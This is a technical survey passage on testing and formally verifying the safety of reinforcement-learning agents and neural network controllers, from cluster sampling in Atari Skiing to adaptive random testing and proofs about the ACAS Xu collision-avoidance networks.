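Without such a check, it is still possible to calculate how often the sampling itself would fail. Suppose a cluster has *N* states, *K* of them unsafe, and the tester picks *n* different states at random. Suppose also that one run always reveals whether a state is unsafe. The tester misses all the unsafe states if every pick comes from the *N* − *K* safe ones. With C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, the hypergeometric formula gives:

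- probability of clearing the cluster by mistake = C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

There are 53,130 ways to choose five states from a cluster of 25. If five of the 25 are unsafe, 15,504 of those choices include none of them, so the tester clears the cluster 29% of the time. The table gives this probability for the four average cluster sizes in the experiment.

| States in the cluster | States tested | 1 unsafe state | 5 unsafe states | One fifth unsafe |
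|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 80% | 29% | 29% |
| 50 | 10 | 80% | 31% | 8% |
| 100 | 20 | 80% | 32% | 0.7% |
| 150 | 30 | 80% | 32% | 0.05% |

The tester misses a single unsafe state four times in five, whatever the size of the cluster, because four fifths of the states always go untested. If there are five unsafe states, the tester misses all five about three times in ten. Larger clusters help only if they also contain more unsafe states, as in the last column, where the tester almost never misses all twenty unsafe states in a cluster of 100.

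A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that a small cluster is safe. If ten of the 25 states are unsafe, all five tests still pass about 6% of the time, so five passes do not firmly rule out that 40% of the cluster is unsafe. In a cluster of 100 states, all twenty tests would pass about as often if 12 states were unsafe.

Testing a larger fraction of each cluster helps more against groups of failures than against isolated ones. If five states in a cluster of 25 are unsafe, eleven tests bring the chance of missing them all below 5%. The tester would need 24 tests, nearly the whole cluster, to get below 5% for a single unsafe state.

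### Missed failures against false alarms

Large clusters seem attractive because each receives more tests, but one failure then condemns more states. To see how the two errors trade off, take 100 states of which five are unsafe, and a budget of twenty tests. The tester can treat the states as one cluster or as four clusters of 25. In the second case, it matters whether the unsafe states all fall in one cluster or spread over the four, with two in one cluster and one in each of the others. These are the average numbers of wrong labels:

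| | False safe verdicts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Four clusters, failures in one of them | 1.5 | 14 |
| Four clusters, failures spread over all | 3.7 | 23 |
| One cluster | 1.6 | 65 |

If the failures lie together, small clusters give fewer missed failures and fewer false alarms. If the failures are scattered, the single large cluster misses fewer than half as many as the small clusters do, but it raises nearly three times as many false alarms. A tester who doesn't know the shape of the unsafe region can't tell in advance which size is better. Marking a whole cluster unsafe after one failure makes sense when failures come in groups, but otherwise it rules out safe states unnecessarily.

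A tester could remove most of the false alarms by testing the rest of a cluster whenever one of its states fails. If each cluster has 25 states and one cluster in twenty fails, testing the other twenty states in that cluster raises the average from five tests per cluster to six. The unsafe label would then apply only to states where the agent had failed. But the extra tests would not correct any false safe verdicts, because those are all in clusters that passed.

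Testing one fifth of each cluster is no more likely to find an isolated failure than testing the same number of high-ranked states at random, since the chance of picking it is 20% either way. Hamlet and Taylor found that, in ordinary software, dividing the inputs into groups helped surprisingly little. In one case they discuss, testing one input from each of 25 groups did as well on average as testing 32 inputs at random. Grouping had a clear advantage only when it led the tester to try more inputs where failures were likely. In Skiing, the importance ranking directs the tests, so any gain in finding failures probably comes from the ranking, while the clusters determine how widely each result is applied.

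### How a false safe verdict spreads backwards

With clusters, a "safe" label is no longer a proof about the model. When the tester labels a cluster safe, all its states become safe end points, so in the model nothing can go wrong from them. If one of them is actually unsafe, its pessimistic estimate is too high, and the error spreads to the states that lead to it.

In the earlier two-state example, suppose the agent goes left from s1 to s2 instead of right to the goal, and then sidesteps. Its true probability of staying safe is 0.5 from both states, below the threshold of 0.85. Suppose also that s2 belongs to a cluster whose tested states all pass. The tester then labels s2 safe and turns it into a safe end point. Both actions in s1 now appear certain to keep the agent safe, so the pessimistic estimate for s1 rises from 0.5 to 1, and the tester labels s1 safe too. It does the same for any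 earlier state from which every action leads to s1 or to some other safe place.

The mistake also makes the tester less likely to discover it. With s2 marked safe, the choice in s1 no longer seems to matter, so s1 has rank 0 and the tester never runs the agent from there. A run from s1 would have gone through s2 and might have exposed the problem. If the tester had marked s2 unsafe, going left would appear to lead to certain failure, the rank of s1 would rise to 1, and the next round would test s1 or a neighbour in its cluster.

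False alarms also spread, but they tend to lead to tests. When a tester wrongly labels a cluster unsafe, the states around it rise in rank, and real runs from those states can show that the agent passes through unharmed. A state is labelled unsafe without a test only if every action from it leads into the mislabelled cluster. The cluster itself keeps its wrong label either way, because it is an end point and has no decisions left to rank.

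The effect can reach far up a ski slope, because the skier moves downhill and many starting positions lead to the same few places above a tree. If the tester misses one unsafe state just above the tree, a strip of snow further up can be wrongly labelled safe, including states the tester never put in any cluster. On the finished map, these labels look the same as those based on sound calculations.

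With one more calculation, a tester could separate the labels that are proved from those that rest on the assumption that clusters are uniform. The tester would treat only the states where a run actually passed as safe end points, and would assume the worst possible action in the untested states of the cleared clusters. In a game without randomness and with a correct model, every label that survived would be proved for the chosen horizon. The number that did not survive would show how much of the map depends on the assumption. Pranger and colleagues do not report this calculation.

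### Why one passing run may prove little

All these calculations assume that one run reveals whether a state is unsafe. That holds if the same start always leads to the same run. If chance plays a part, an unsafe state can pass. Hamlet and Taylor use the standard formula for this, in which θ is the probability that a single test fails:

- probability of at least one failure in *n* independent tests = 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

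Suppose the skier has a 10% chance of hitting a tree from every state in a cluster of 25. All 25 states are unsafe at a threshold of either 0.95 or 1.0. Each test run has a 90% chance of passing, so the chance that all five pass is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The tester is therefore more likely than not to clear a cluster in which every state is unsafe. No choice of clusters could prevent this, because all the states in this cluster already have the same risk.

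With a threshold below 1, a single failure is not conclusive either. If every state in a cluster has a 97% chance of staying safe, every state meets a threshold of 0.95. Yet at least one of five runs fails about 14% of the time, and at least one of twenty runs fails about 46% of the time. A rule that rejects a cluster after one failure would therefore discard almost half of such clusters with 100 states. The rule suits the threshold of 1.0 that Pranger and colleagues chose for Skiing, where one genuine collision shows that a state fails.

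Randomness may have been a small problem in their experiment. An emulator, a program that imitates a console, normally behaves identically when given the same inputs from the same starting point. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) relies on this to check two new versions of an Atari emulator. Its test programs feed identical inputs to a new version and to the original, then compare their internal states byte by byte, which would be useless if the original behaved differently each time. If the policy also always chose the same action in the same situation, repeating a run would add no new information.

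This repeatability applies to the game's full memory, but the model describes a state by only four numbers. Two moments of play can have the same position, tilt and speed but differ in something the model omits, such as a fraction of a pixel or a timer. If the difference affects what happens next, a run tests only one of several situations that share the same four numbers. Researchers also sometimes add randomness to Atari games, for example by making the game occasionally repeat the player's last action, so that an agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

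### Other ways to group states

Grouping states by the agent's behaviour may work better than grouping them by distance on the slope. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) groups states by how much each input feature contributes to the agent's choice of action, a quantity called a Shapley value. The method runs k-means on these values, with one cluster for each available action. It then labels states near the borders between clusters with the action the policy chooses there, and fits a simple model to them to explain the policy.

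Clusters of this kind might separate a skier who turns because of a tree on the left from one who turns because of a gate on the right, even if the two are only a few pixels apart. But the method explains decisions and does not extend safety verdicts from tested states to untested ones. An agent may turn away from a tree for the same reason at ten metres and at one metre, but hit it only when it turns at one metre.

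Another option is to group whole runs. *Learning from the Test* (2026) does this with runs in which an agent failed. It measures the distance between runs with dynamic time warping, which can align sequences of different lengths, and then repeatedly merges the two closest groups. Unlike with k-means, the tester doesn't have to set the number of clusters in advance, but does have to choose how different two groups must be to count as separate. Raising this threshold reduced the number of groups, though Walker2D, a simulated walking robot, still had hundreds at the loosest of three settings. The grouping covers only known failures, so it can't be used to infer anything about untested states.

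Levin and Chockler (2024), in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, cluster states by their joint effect on the agent's success. They start from the single-state ranking of Pouget and colleagues, who replaced some of an agent's decisions with a default action and watched whether its runs failed. Levin and Chockler suspect that in complex environments no single decision matters much, while several together may matter a great deal. They can't try every possible set of decisions, because the number of sets is far too large, so they sample them:

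1. In one series of runs, replace most of the agent's decisions with the default, which is to repeat the previous action. When a run still succeeds, record the few states where the agent's own decision remained.
2. In a second series, replace only a few decisions. When a run fails, record the states where the default took over.
3. Give each recorded state a score, and put the scores for each set of states in a list.
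4. Find states whose scores rise and fall together across the lists, and make each such group a cluster.
5. Run the agent with its own decisions in one cluster and the default everywhere else. Rank the clusters by the average reward.

The scores adapt a formula that search engines use to judge how important a word is to a document, with a recorded set of states in place of the document and a state in place of the word. Let *R* be the average reward of the runs with that set, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A state from the first series scores *R*², which is close to 1 if a few decisions were enough for a high reward. A state from the second series scores *R*² − 1, which is close to −1 if replacing a few decisions ruined the result. States that appear in many sets count for less. For step 4, Levin and Chockler use principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of variables that account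 for most of the variation in the data. Each cluster consists of the states with the largest weights in one combination.

Levin and Chockler tested the ranking by restoring the agent's decisions cluster by cluster and measuring how quickly its reward recovered. In the Atari games Bowling and Krull, restoring clusters recovered most of the reward with fewer restored states than the single-state ranking needed. A much simpler ranking, by how often the agent visits each state, also performed well. In Bowling, one version of the clustering reached 80% of the original reward with slightly fewer of the agent's own actions, but the simple ranking reached 95% sooner. In Krull, another version of the clustering did best. The method worked best in these two games, and in many of the others tested it beat only one of the two rival rankings. Levin and Chockler recommend trying several rankings.

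The importance rank measures the effect of one decision, assuming the best possible decisions afterwards. Two decisions can therefore each look harmless by that measure and still cause an accident together. Importance-driven testing deals with this by recomputing the ranks after each round, which requires a model. Levin and Chockler's idea also addresses the problem, but requires only the ability to run the agent and override its actions.

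However, a test result for one state in Levin and Chockler's clusters can't be applied to the others in the same cluster, because those states may have nothing in common except that they matter together. A state may also belong to several clusters or to none, which leaves parts of the state space unlabeled. Levin and Chockler suggest a more modest use for the clusters, narrowing down where an engineer should look for problems in a policy, but they did not test with users whether this helps.

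## Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car: do failures lie together?

The Skiing experiment relied on failures lying together but did not measure whether they did. Lin and colleagues checked this directly in a 2026 study by running up to 100,000 tests on each of nine trained agents and plotting where the failures fell. The study builds on terms and methods from ordinary software testing, where researchers had asked the same question decades earlier.

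### Blocks, strips and points

In 1996, Chan and colleagues distinguished three patterns in the inputs on which numerical programs fail. In a block pattern, the failing inputs fill a compact area. In a strip pattern, they fill a long, thin area, and in a point pattern, they are scattered among inputs the program handles correctly. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) gives a short example of a faulty program for each.

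Failures can form strips when a program switches from one rule to another in slightly the wrong place. The delivery robot needs *v*²/2 tiles to stop from speed *v*, so it has to start braking at that distance from the hole. If it has learned to brake half a tile too late, the states where it keeps rolling when it should brake form a band half a tile wide along the curve *v*²/2. A verdict from one state in the band applies to states far along the band, but only to nearby states across it. K-means tends to form compact clusters, so a cluster that covers part of a strip also includes states outside the strip.

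*Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) reviews the early evidence that failures form connected regions. Bishop examined control functions for nuclear reactors in 1993 and found that nearly every fault caused failures in one connected region. Chan and colleagues argued that failures form blocks and strips much more often than isolated points. All of this evidence comes from programs that people wrote, and it does not necessarily apply to a trained network, which has no line of code with a wrong condition in it.

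### Testing far from earlier passes

Adaptive random testing methods exploit these patterns. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes their underlying assumption that an input's neighbours probably share its result, whether pass or fail. A tester who clusters states uses the same assumption to label untested states. Adaptive random testing uses it only to choose what to test next, so a wrong assumption wastes tests but does not cause unsafe states to be labelled safe.

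The original version generates several random candidates, measures how far each one is from the nearest test already run, and runs the candidate with the greatest distance. Chen and colleagues tested it on 12 numerical programs with deliberately inserted errors. For most of them, it needed on average 30–50% fewer tests than random testing to reach the first failure.

Spacing tests evenly can't reduce their number much more than that. Suppose all failures lie in one block that covers 1/400 of the input space, and the tester knows its size and shape but not its position. Random testing needs 400 tests on average to hit it. The best plan is a grid of about 400 points, spaced so that the block must contain one of them. Each point is equally likely to be the one in the block, so the tester finds it after about 200 tests on average. Chen and colleagues summarise a proof that no method can cut the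 number of tests by more than half without using information about where the failures are.

Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, tried the method on 3,727 programs with inserted errors and judged it impractical in most situations because calculating the distances between tests took too long. On one simple program, random testing found failures within milliseconds. They also objected that earlier studies had used programs that failed unrealistically often. The time spent calculating distances matters less when each test is slow. Huang and colleagues recommend spreading tests out if choosing the next test takes much less time than running it, which is often the case when testing an agent in a simulator.

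### How the 2026 method spreads its tests

The method of Lin and colleagues, Prior Random Testing, adds a guess about where failures are likely. A test is a starting configuration, and nobody interferes with the run after that. They also fixed the random seed, so a given test always has the same result. They used four environments:

- Cart Pole: a test sets the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The agent fails if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees or the cart moves too far from the centre within 500 steps.
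- Lunar Lander: a test sets the horizontal and vertical push on a spacecraft that has to land safely on a pad.
- Mountain Car: a test sets the position and velocity of a car that has to build up momentum in a valley and climb a hill within 200 steps.
- Humanoid: a test makes small changes to 47 numbers that describe the posture and motion of a simulated robot. The robot has to walk for 1,000 steps without falling.

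Lin and colleagues checked that a better agent can succeed even from the hardest starts, so the failures they found were due to weaknesses in the agents rather than impossible starts.

Finding the point furthest from all earlier tests is a hard problem in many dimensions, so their method builds each new test one number at a time:

1. For each number, look at the values in earlier tests and find the widest gap.
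2. Take the number whose gap is widest relative to its range, and give the new test a value in that gap.
3. Keep only the earlier tests that have a similar value for that number.
4. Repeat with the remaining numbers until the new test is complete.

If earlier tests used the values 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the next value is about 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest earlier value. After that comes 0.5, the middle of the widest gap between earlier values, which is 0.2 from the nearest one. Without step 3, the method could spread out the values of each number well but leave whole combinations untested. With 10,000 earlier tests and four numbers, the method keeps the closest tenth each time.

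As the example shows, the method visits the edges of the range early. This suits Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Humanoid, where Lin and colleagues expected the most extreme starts to be the hardest. In Mountain Car, they expected the hardest start to be a standstill near the bottom of the valley, in the middle of the range, so they applied a formula that moves the edge values to the middle.

The table gives the average number of tests up to the first failure, over 20 repetitions.

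| | Prior Random Testing | Random testing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 63 | 492 | 87% |
| Lunar Lander | 70 | 533 | 87% |
| Mountain Car | 444 | 2,177 | 80% |
| Humanoid | 525 | 1,261 | 58% |

In the first three environments, the reductions are far above the 50% that even spacing alone could achieve, so most of the gain must come from testing in the right places first. These results are therefore stronger evidence that people can guess where an agent will fail than that failures form blocks.

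The Humanoid result is less clear. Lin and colleagues found 112 failures with this agent in 100,000 random tests, so random testing should need about 893 tests on average to find one. The figure of 1,261 from 20 repetitions was probably high by chance. Compared with 893, the reduction is 41%, which could come from spacing the tests evenly.

The failures in Mountain Car lay slightly further up the slope than expected. MDPFuzz, a rival method guided by the agent's reward, needed only 96 tests there because rewards were low around the failures. In Cart Pole, every successful run earned the same reward, so the reward could not guide the search, and MDPFuzz needed 2,341 tests.

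Prior Random Testing took 1.85 seconds to find a failure in Cart Pole, against 15.2 for random testing, and 166 seconds against 393 in Humanoid, so the slow calculations that Arcuri and Briand criticised were not a problem here. Their other objection still partly applies. The four agents failed in between 56 and 226 of 100,000 random tests, and Lin and colleagues had repeated the training until each agent had at least one failure but fewer than 500. An agent that fails once in ten million starts may have a different failure pattern.

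### Where the failures lay

To study patterns of failure, Lin and colleagues trained three agents for each of Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, using eight training algorithms in all, one of them in two environments. In each environment, they found blocks of failures across the different algorithms where they had expected the task to be hardest. They also found isolated failures elsewhere.

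The survey by Marzari and colleagues holds that failures often come from structured regions, and the blocks fit that view. They also suggest that a map of one agent's failures can show where to test its successor first, even if the successor was trained differently. The successor still needs its own tests, since it may pass in part of the block or fail outside it.

Lin and colleagues judged the patterns by eye from plots and did not calculate how often a failing test's neighbours fail. Their method puts extra tests where they expect failures, which makes blocks of failures easier to see. However, their plots of purely random tests also show failures concentrated in one part of the range, such as the left side in Cart Pole.

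The Cart Pole plots show only two of the four state variables at a time, so two failures that look adjacent may differ greatly in the other two. A failure that looks isolated may also belong to a small failing block, because 100,000 evenly spaced tests in four dimensions allow only about 18 values per dimension. A block that spans a twentieth of each range would therefore contain at most one test.

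An "unsafe" verdict inside a block of failures probably holds for neighbouring states as well. A "safe" verdict is harder to extend because a sample will usually miss an isolated failure, as in the Skiing calculation.

### An area that a focused search missed

Lin and colleagues also compared how widely different methods spread 10,000 tests. One method, a search called QD, concentrates on variations of a failure once it has found one. It found many failures in Cart Pole but missed those where the cart starts almost at rest at the left end of its permitted range (near position −0.9 and velocity 0). Lin and colleagues say QD would have had difficulty finding these even with more tests.

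A map drawn from QD's results would show this area as safe. With random sampling, a tester can at least calculate the chance of missing a block of a given size. A search that keeps returning to known failures allows no such simple calculation, because the number of tests does not indicate how much of the space it has covered. QD is useful for collecting many examples of a known weakness, but a map also needs tests in places where nobody has seen a failure.

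### Why nobody could map the Humanoid

Lin and colleagues did not try to plot the failure pattern of the Humanoid. Even two values for each of its 47 numbers give 2⁴⁷ combinations, which is about 1.4 × 10¹⁴, not the roughly 10¹¹ they report. At roughly 0.3 seconds per test, the average in their experiment, running all of them would take about 1.4 million years.

The next table shows how quickly the problem grows. The third column gives the number of values per dimension in an even grid of 100,000 tests. The last column gives the width of the failure region as a share of each dimension's range, assuming that all the failures of the agents in the first experiment form a single block with the same relative width in every dimension.

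| | Dimensions | Values per dimension | Width of the failing block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2 | 316 | 2% |
| Lunar Lander | 2 | 316 | 4% |
| Cart Pole | 4 | 18 | 22% |
| Humanoid | 47 | 1.3 | 87% |

A block that contains about 0.1% of the Humanoid's starting configurations would have to span 87% of the range in each of the 47 dimensions. Two starts inside this block can differ by most of the range in every dimension, while a start just outside it may differ from one inside by a tiny amount in a single dimension. Distance is then a poor guide to whether two starts have the same outcome, even when the failures form one block.

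Mapping might still be possible if the robot's falls depend on only a few of the 47 numbers. Lin and colleagues plotted the pair of numbers for which the falls were most concentrated, and the falls clustered in two corners of the plot. But they chose this pair from 1,081, and among that many, some pair will look concentrated by chance.

Research on adaptive random testing offers little evidence about such cases. Huang and colleagues found that most simulation studies used four dimensions or fewer, and all included failure regions with regular shapes, such as squares. They list low dimension and compact failure regions among the conditions in which the method does well.

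### Part-X: leaving regions undecided

A tester can also estimate how similar neighbouring results are, instead of assuming it. *PART-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) does this with the margin by which a system passes or fails. If an aircraft must stay above the ground, the margin is its lowest altitude during the run, and a negative margin means a crash.

Their program fits a Gaussian process to the margins. This is a statistical model that predicts the margin at an untested point and also gives the uncertainty of the prediction, which is small near tested points and larger far from them. The program then proceeds as follows:

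1. Test some points in a region, fit a Gaussian process to them, and add tests where the model predicts that a low margin is likely.
2. Calculate a cautious lower and upper limit for the margin across the whole region.
3. If the lower limit is above zero, label the region satisfying. If the upper limit is below zero, label it violating.
4. Otherwise, split the region in two and repeat, until the region reaches a minimum size or the test budget runs out.

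The program keeps testing labelled regions and withdraws a label if new results contradict it. Each region has its own model, so the margin can change slowly in one part of the space and quickly in another. The result is a map of satisfying, violating and undecided regions, with an estimate of the failing volume, the share of the whole space where the system fails.

Pedrielli and colleagues tried Part-X on a simulated F-16 fighter with an automatic system for avoiding the ground. This was a standard control problem, not a learned agent. Each test sets the aircraft's three starting angles, and the aircraft must not hit the ground within 15 seconds. For each starting altitude, they ran Part-X 50 times, with 5,000 simulations per run, and compared it with random testing.

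| Starting altitude | Part-X runs that found a crash | Random runs that found a crash | Estimated failing share, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 feet | 50 | 50 | 687 |
| 2,338 feet | 35 | 15 | 4.9 |
| 2,338.4 feet | 4 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 2,338.5 feet | 0 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 2,350 feet | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 2,400 feet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 2,338.5 feet, neither method found a crash, but in the closest call that Part-X found, the aircraft cleared the ground by less than an inch. The model still estimates that a small share of starts would fail. The confidence interval for that share includes zero, so the aircraft may be safe from every start at that altitude. But the interval also includes zero at 2,338 feet, where 35 runs found crashes, so an interval that includes zero is not evidence of safety.

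Undecided regions reduce the risk of wrongly labeling a region safe, but a cautious user who treats them as unsafe will get more false alarms. On one of three mathematical test functions, the violating and undecided regions together covered three to four times the true failing area. Using the model's predictions inside those regions gave a much closer estimate of that area.

Part-X still depends on similarity, because a Gaussian process assumes that nearby points have related margins. If an agent fails at one isolated point surrounded by passes with wide margins, Part-X may label the whole region satisfying. Pedrielli and colleagues prove limits on the volume that Part-X mislabels, but they assume that the model's settings are known, whereas Part-X estimates some of them from the tests. Part-X also needs a margin that varies between successful runs, so Cart Pole's reward would not work, though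 the pole's largest tilt might. Pedrielli and colleagues left higher dimensions to later work.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) later used the same kind of model more cautiously. It fitted a Gaussian process to 1,000 simulated runs, but used it only to decide how to split the regions and which to examine first. A verifier then had to prove each verdict, so a bad prediction could slow the analysis but could not produce a false label.

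### STACHE: measuring how far a decision extends

A verdict on one state can be extended to similar states only if the agent makes similar decisions in them. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) gives an exact way to check this. It describes a state by a list of factors, such as a taxi's row, its column and its passenger's location. Two states are neighbours if they differ in only one factor, either by one step if the factor is numerical or by any change of value if it has no order, such as a colour.

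The program starts from one state and queries the policy in all neighbouring states. It continues outwards from each neighbour where the policy makes the same decision, and stops when the policy makes a different decision in every state surrounding the region. Elashkin and Grumberg call the result a robustness region. The program also reports the smallest changes to the original state that alter the decision.

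They tested it on Taxi, a game with 500 states in which a taxi has to fetch a passenger and drive to a destination. In one state, the taxi is already at the passenger's location. An untrained agent tried to drive into a wall there, and its decision held across a region of nine states. A half-trained agent and a fully trained one both picked up the passenger, and that decision held across a region of three states that differed only in the destination. In another state, the half-trained agent drove the wrong way, and its decision held only in that state. The fully trained agent correctly drove south, and its decision held across a region of 125 states.

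The size of a region therefore does not show whether a decision is good. Picking up a passenger is correct in very few states, so a small region for that decision is a sign of precision. But in a 6 × 6 gridworld, Elashkin and Grumberg found a state where the region for moving forward contained only two states, compared with 16 for a similar state. They took the two-state region as a sign that the agent was brittle.

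A robustness region can also contain unsafe states, because the same decision, such as rolling forward, is harmless far from the hole and disastrous at its edge. A tester could still use the method to check whether the policy makes the same decision throughout a cluster before testing it. If it doesn't, a result from one state is weaker evidence about the others, and the tester can split the cluster by decision. This check requires only queries to the policy, which usually take far less time than full runs.

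The search must visit every state in the region, so it is slow for large regions. Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shorter version that stops once it finds the nearest changes that alter the decision, but it does not map the whole region. The results also depend on which factors the user chooses. If the factors are the pixels of a camera image, neighbouring states differ in a single pixel, and an engineer learns little about where the agent is unsafe from knowing which pixel changes the decision.

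## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving verdicts for whole regions

STACHE has to query every state in a region to show how far a decision extends, which is impossible when the inputs vary continuously, as an aircraft's distance and speed do. For small neural networks, a verifier program can instead prove a statement about every point in a region at once. Much of the research on such proofs has used the same set of networks, which keep drones from colliding with other aircraft.

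### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left or right (turn at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left or right (3 degrees per second). Its designers first calculated the advisories from a Markov decision process and stored them in a lookup table (Bak and Tran, 2022, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*). *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) puts the table's size at over 2 gigabytes, too much for the computers on older aircraft. Engineers therefore trained 45 neural networks to approximate the table in about 3 megabytes. The networks learned by imitation, not by trial and error, but they still form a policy that assigns an action to each state.

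Each network has five inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction in which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading
- the drone's own speed
- the intruder's speed

The system chooses among 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has 300 neurons across six hidden layers. The chosen network scores every advisory, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

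The neurons are ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Once the case for each neuron is fixed, the network reduces to a simple linear formula. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, a number with 91 digits. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a solver that leaves most of these cases open and considers a neuron's two cases separately only when necessary. They used it to prove, for example, that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away. They also showed that checking even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

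### Clusters that a solver can check

A solver needs a region to check. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, let a clustering algorithm propose the regions. They took 2,662,704 inputs to one of the networks, each labelled with its correct advisory, and proceeded as follows:

1. Divide the inputs into clusters with k-means, as in the Skiing experiment.
2. Split any cluster that contains more than one advisory, and repeat until every cluster has a single one.
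3. Draw a ball around the centre of each cluster. Its radius is the average distance of the cluster's inputs from the centre, which leaves out the thinly populated edges.
4. Keep the densest clusters, meaning those with the most inputs relative to their radius.
5. For each of the other four advisories, ask Reluplex whether any point in the ball makes the network prefer it to the cluster's own advisory.

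In Skiing, the verdict on a cluster was based on a sample of one fifth of it. Here, the known inputs are used only to choose where to look, and the solver's answer applies to every point in the region it checks. If the solver finds a counterexample, it returns that point.

The clustering produced 7,100 clusters with more than one input. Gopinath and colleagues ran Reluplex on the 40 densest, for up to 12 hours each:

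| Result | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Proved safe against all other advisories | 18 |
| Proved safe against some, out of time on the rest | 9 |
| Out of time without any result | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |

These add up to 36, and the paper does not account for the other four. A year later, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) reported proofs for 177 regions, of which 125 were complete and 52 ruled out only particular advisories. A partial proof can still be useful. If the right advisory is "strong right", a proof that the network never selects "strong left" rules out the worst mistake, even if "weak right" remains possible.

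Păsăreanu and colleagues give one region explicitly, centred on (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33) in rescaled units. It contains every input whose five absolute differences from the centre add up to at most 0.28, and the network's output is "clear of conflict" for all of them. An onboard computer can check within microseconds whether the current input lies in such a region, and Păsăreanu and colleagues propose a guard that switches to a fail-safe action when it doesn't. But the regions are small. If each rescaled input has a range of 1, this one fills about 0.05% of the input space, and 177 regions of the same size would fill at most 8%. The guard would intervene much of the time unless flights spend most of their time in the proved regions.

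The 2017 proofs also cover much less than the original balls. Gopinath and colleagues clustered the inputs by straight-line distance, which Reluplex can't handle, so they checked only the points whose coordinate differences from the centre add up to at most the radius. In two dimensions, these points form a diamond that fills 64% of the circle around it. In five dimensions, they fill only about 5% of the ball. Gopinath and colleagues say that a proof holds only for the part they checked.

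Even there, the solver proves only that the network is consistent, so its advisory could still be wrong. The advisory treated as correct comes from the labels, and Gopinath and colleagues warn that a cluster and the network can agree on a wrong one if the labelled inputs are not representative. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, the labels were the network's own outputs, which were then verified. Any error missed in that check would lead to a false safe verdict that the solver had formally proved.

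### Were the counterexamples harmless?

The developers of the networks thought a counterexample was likely to be a real error only if the intruder's heading and both speeds matched those of nearby inputs that the network handled correctly. Gopinath and colleagues therefore repeated the search with these three inputs fixed, and still found counterexamples in four of the six clusters. Experts on ACAS Xu confirmed that these were real errors, but dismissed them as border cases that were not especially interesting or crucial.

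They may be right. When an intruder approaches head-on, a turn to either side may avoid it, so the table has to switch from left to right somewhere, and little is lost if the network switches slightly too early. However, of the four counterexamples that Gopinath and colleagues illustrate, three are strong turns in the wrong direction, and the fourth is a strong turn where none was needed. The method also shrank the clusters and used the densest ones to avoid borders, so it would probably find more such errors in the parts it left out. A single wrong turn may be harmless, depending on the advisories that follow it, but nobody had checked those, so the dismissal rested on expert judgement rather than a test.

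### Splitting the space until every box is safe or unsafe

DeepSafe gives no verdict on the space between its clusters. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) cover the whole space instead. They start with a single box that contains every input to which a safety property applies, and put two questions to a verifier:

1. Does any point in the box violate the property? If not, the box is safe.
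2. Does any point satisfy it? If not, the box is unsafe.
3. If there are points of both kinds, cut the box in half and start again with each half.

Part-X also splits regions it can't decide, but it labels them using statistical predictions, while this method proves every label. The violation rate is the total volume of the unsafe boxes divided by the volume of the original box. In one example, a network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and should never produce a negative output. On a grid with steps of 0.01, 8,951 of the 10,201 points violate this property, a violation rate of 87.7%. An ordinary verifier would return one violating point and stop.

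Counting violations is harder than finding one. Marzari and colleagues prove that the counting problem is #P-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Exact counting took three to four hours for networks with two inputs and 64 neurons, and with five inputs it had not finished after 24 hours.

They therefore developed an approximate method, CountingProVe:

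1. Collect some violating points and cut the box so that about half of them lie on each side.
2. Choose one side at random and discard the other.
3. After *s* cuts, when the box is small enough, count the violations in it exactly.
4. Multiply the count by 2ˢ, convert it to a share of the original box, and lower the result slightly by multiplying it by 2⁻ᵝ, where β is a small number.
5. Repeat the whole procedure *t* times and keep the lowest result.

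Each violating point survives a cut with probability one half, even if the cut is badly placed, so the average result is exactly 2⁻ᵝ times the true rate. A quantity that can't be negative exceeds *k* times its average with probability at most 1/*k*. One result is therefore too high with probability at most 2⁻ᵝ, and the lowest of *t* results is too high only if all of them are:

- probability that the lower bound is wrong ≤ 2⁻ᵝᵗ

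With β = 0.02 and *t* = 350, this is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. Applying the same procedure to the safe points gives an upper bound on the violation rate.

Marzari and colleagues applied CountingProVe to a property that 34 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks violate. The property applies when the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone, and requires that "clear of conflict" never receive the worst score. For network 2.7, which is used after a "weak left" with about 60 seconds left until the aircraft reach the same altitude, the violation rate is between 2.35% and 5.22%. An ordinary verifier returns a single counterexample, which doesn't show how much of the region is unsafe. Because the intruder is far away, an "unsafe" output here may cause a needless turn, but not necessarily a collision.

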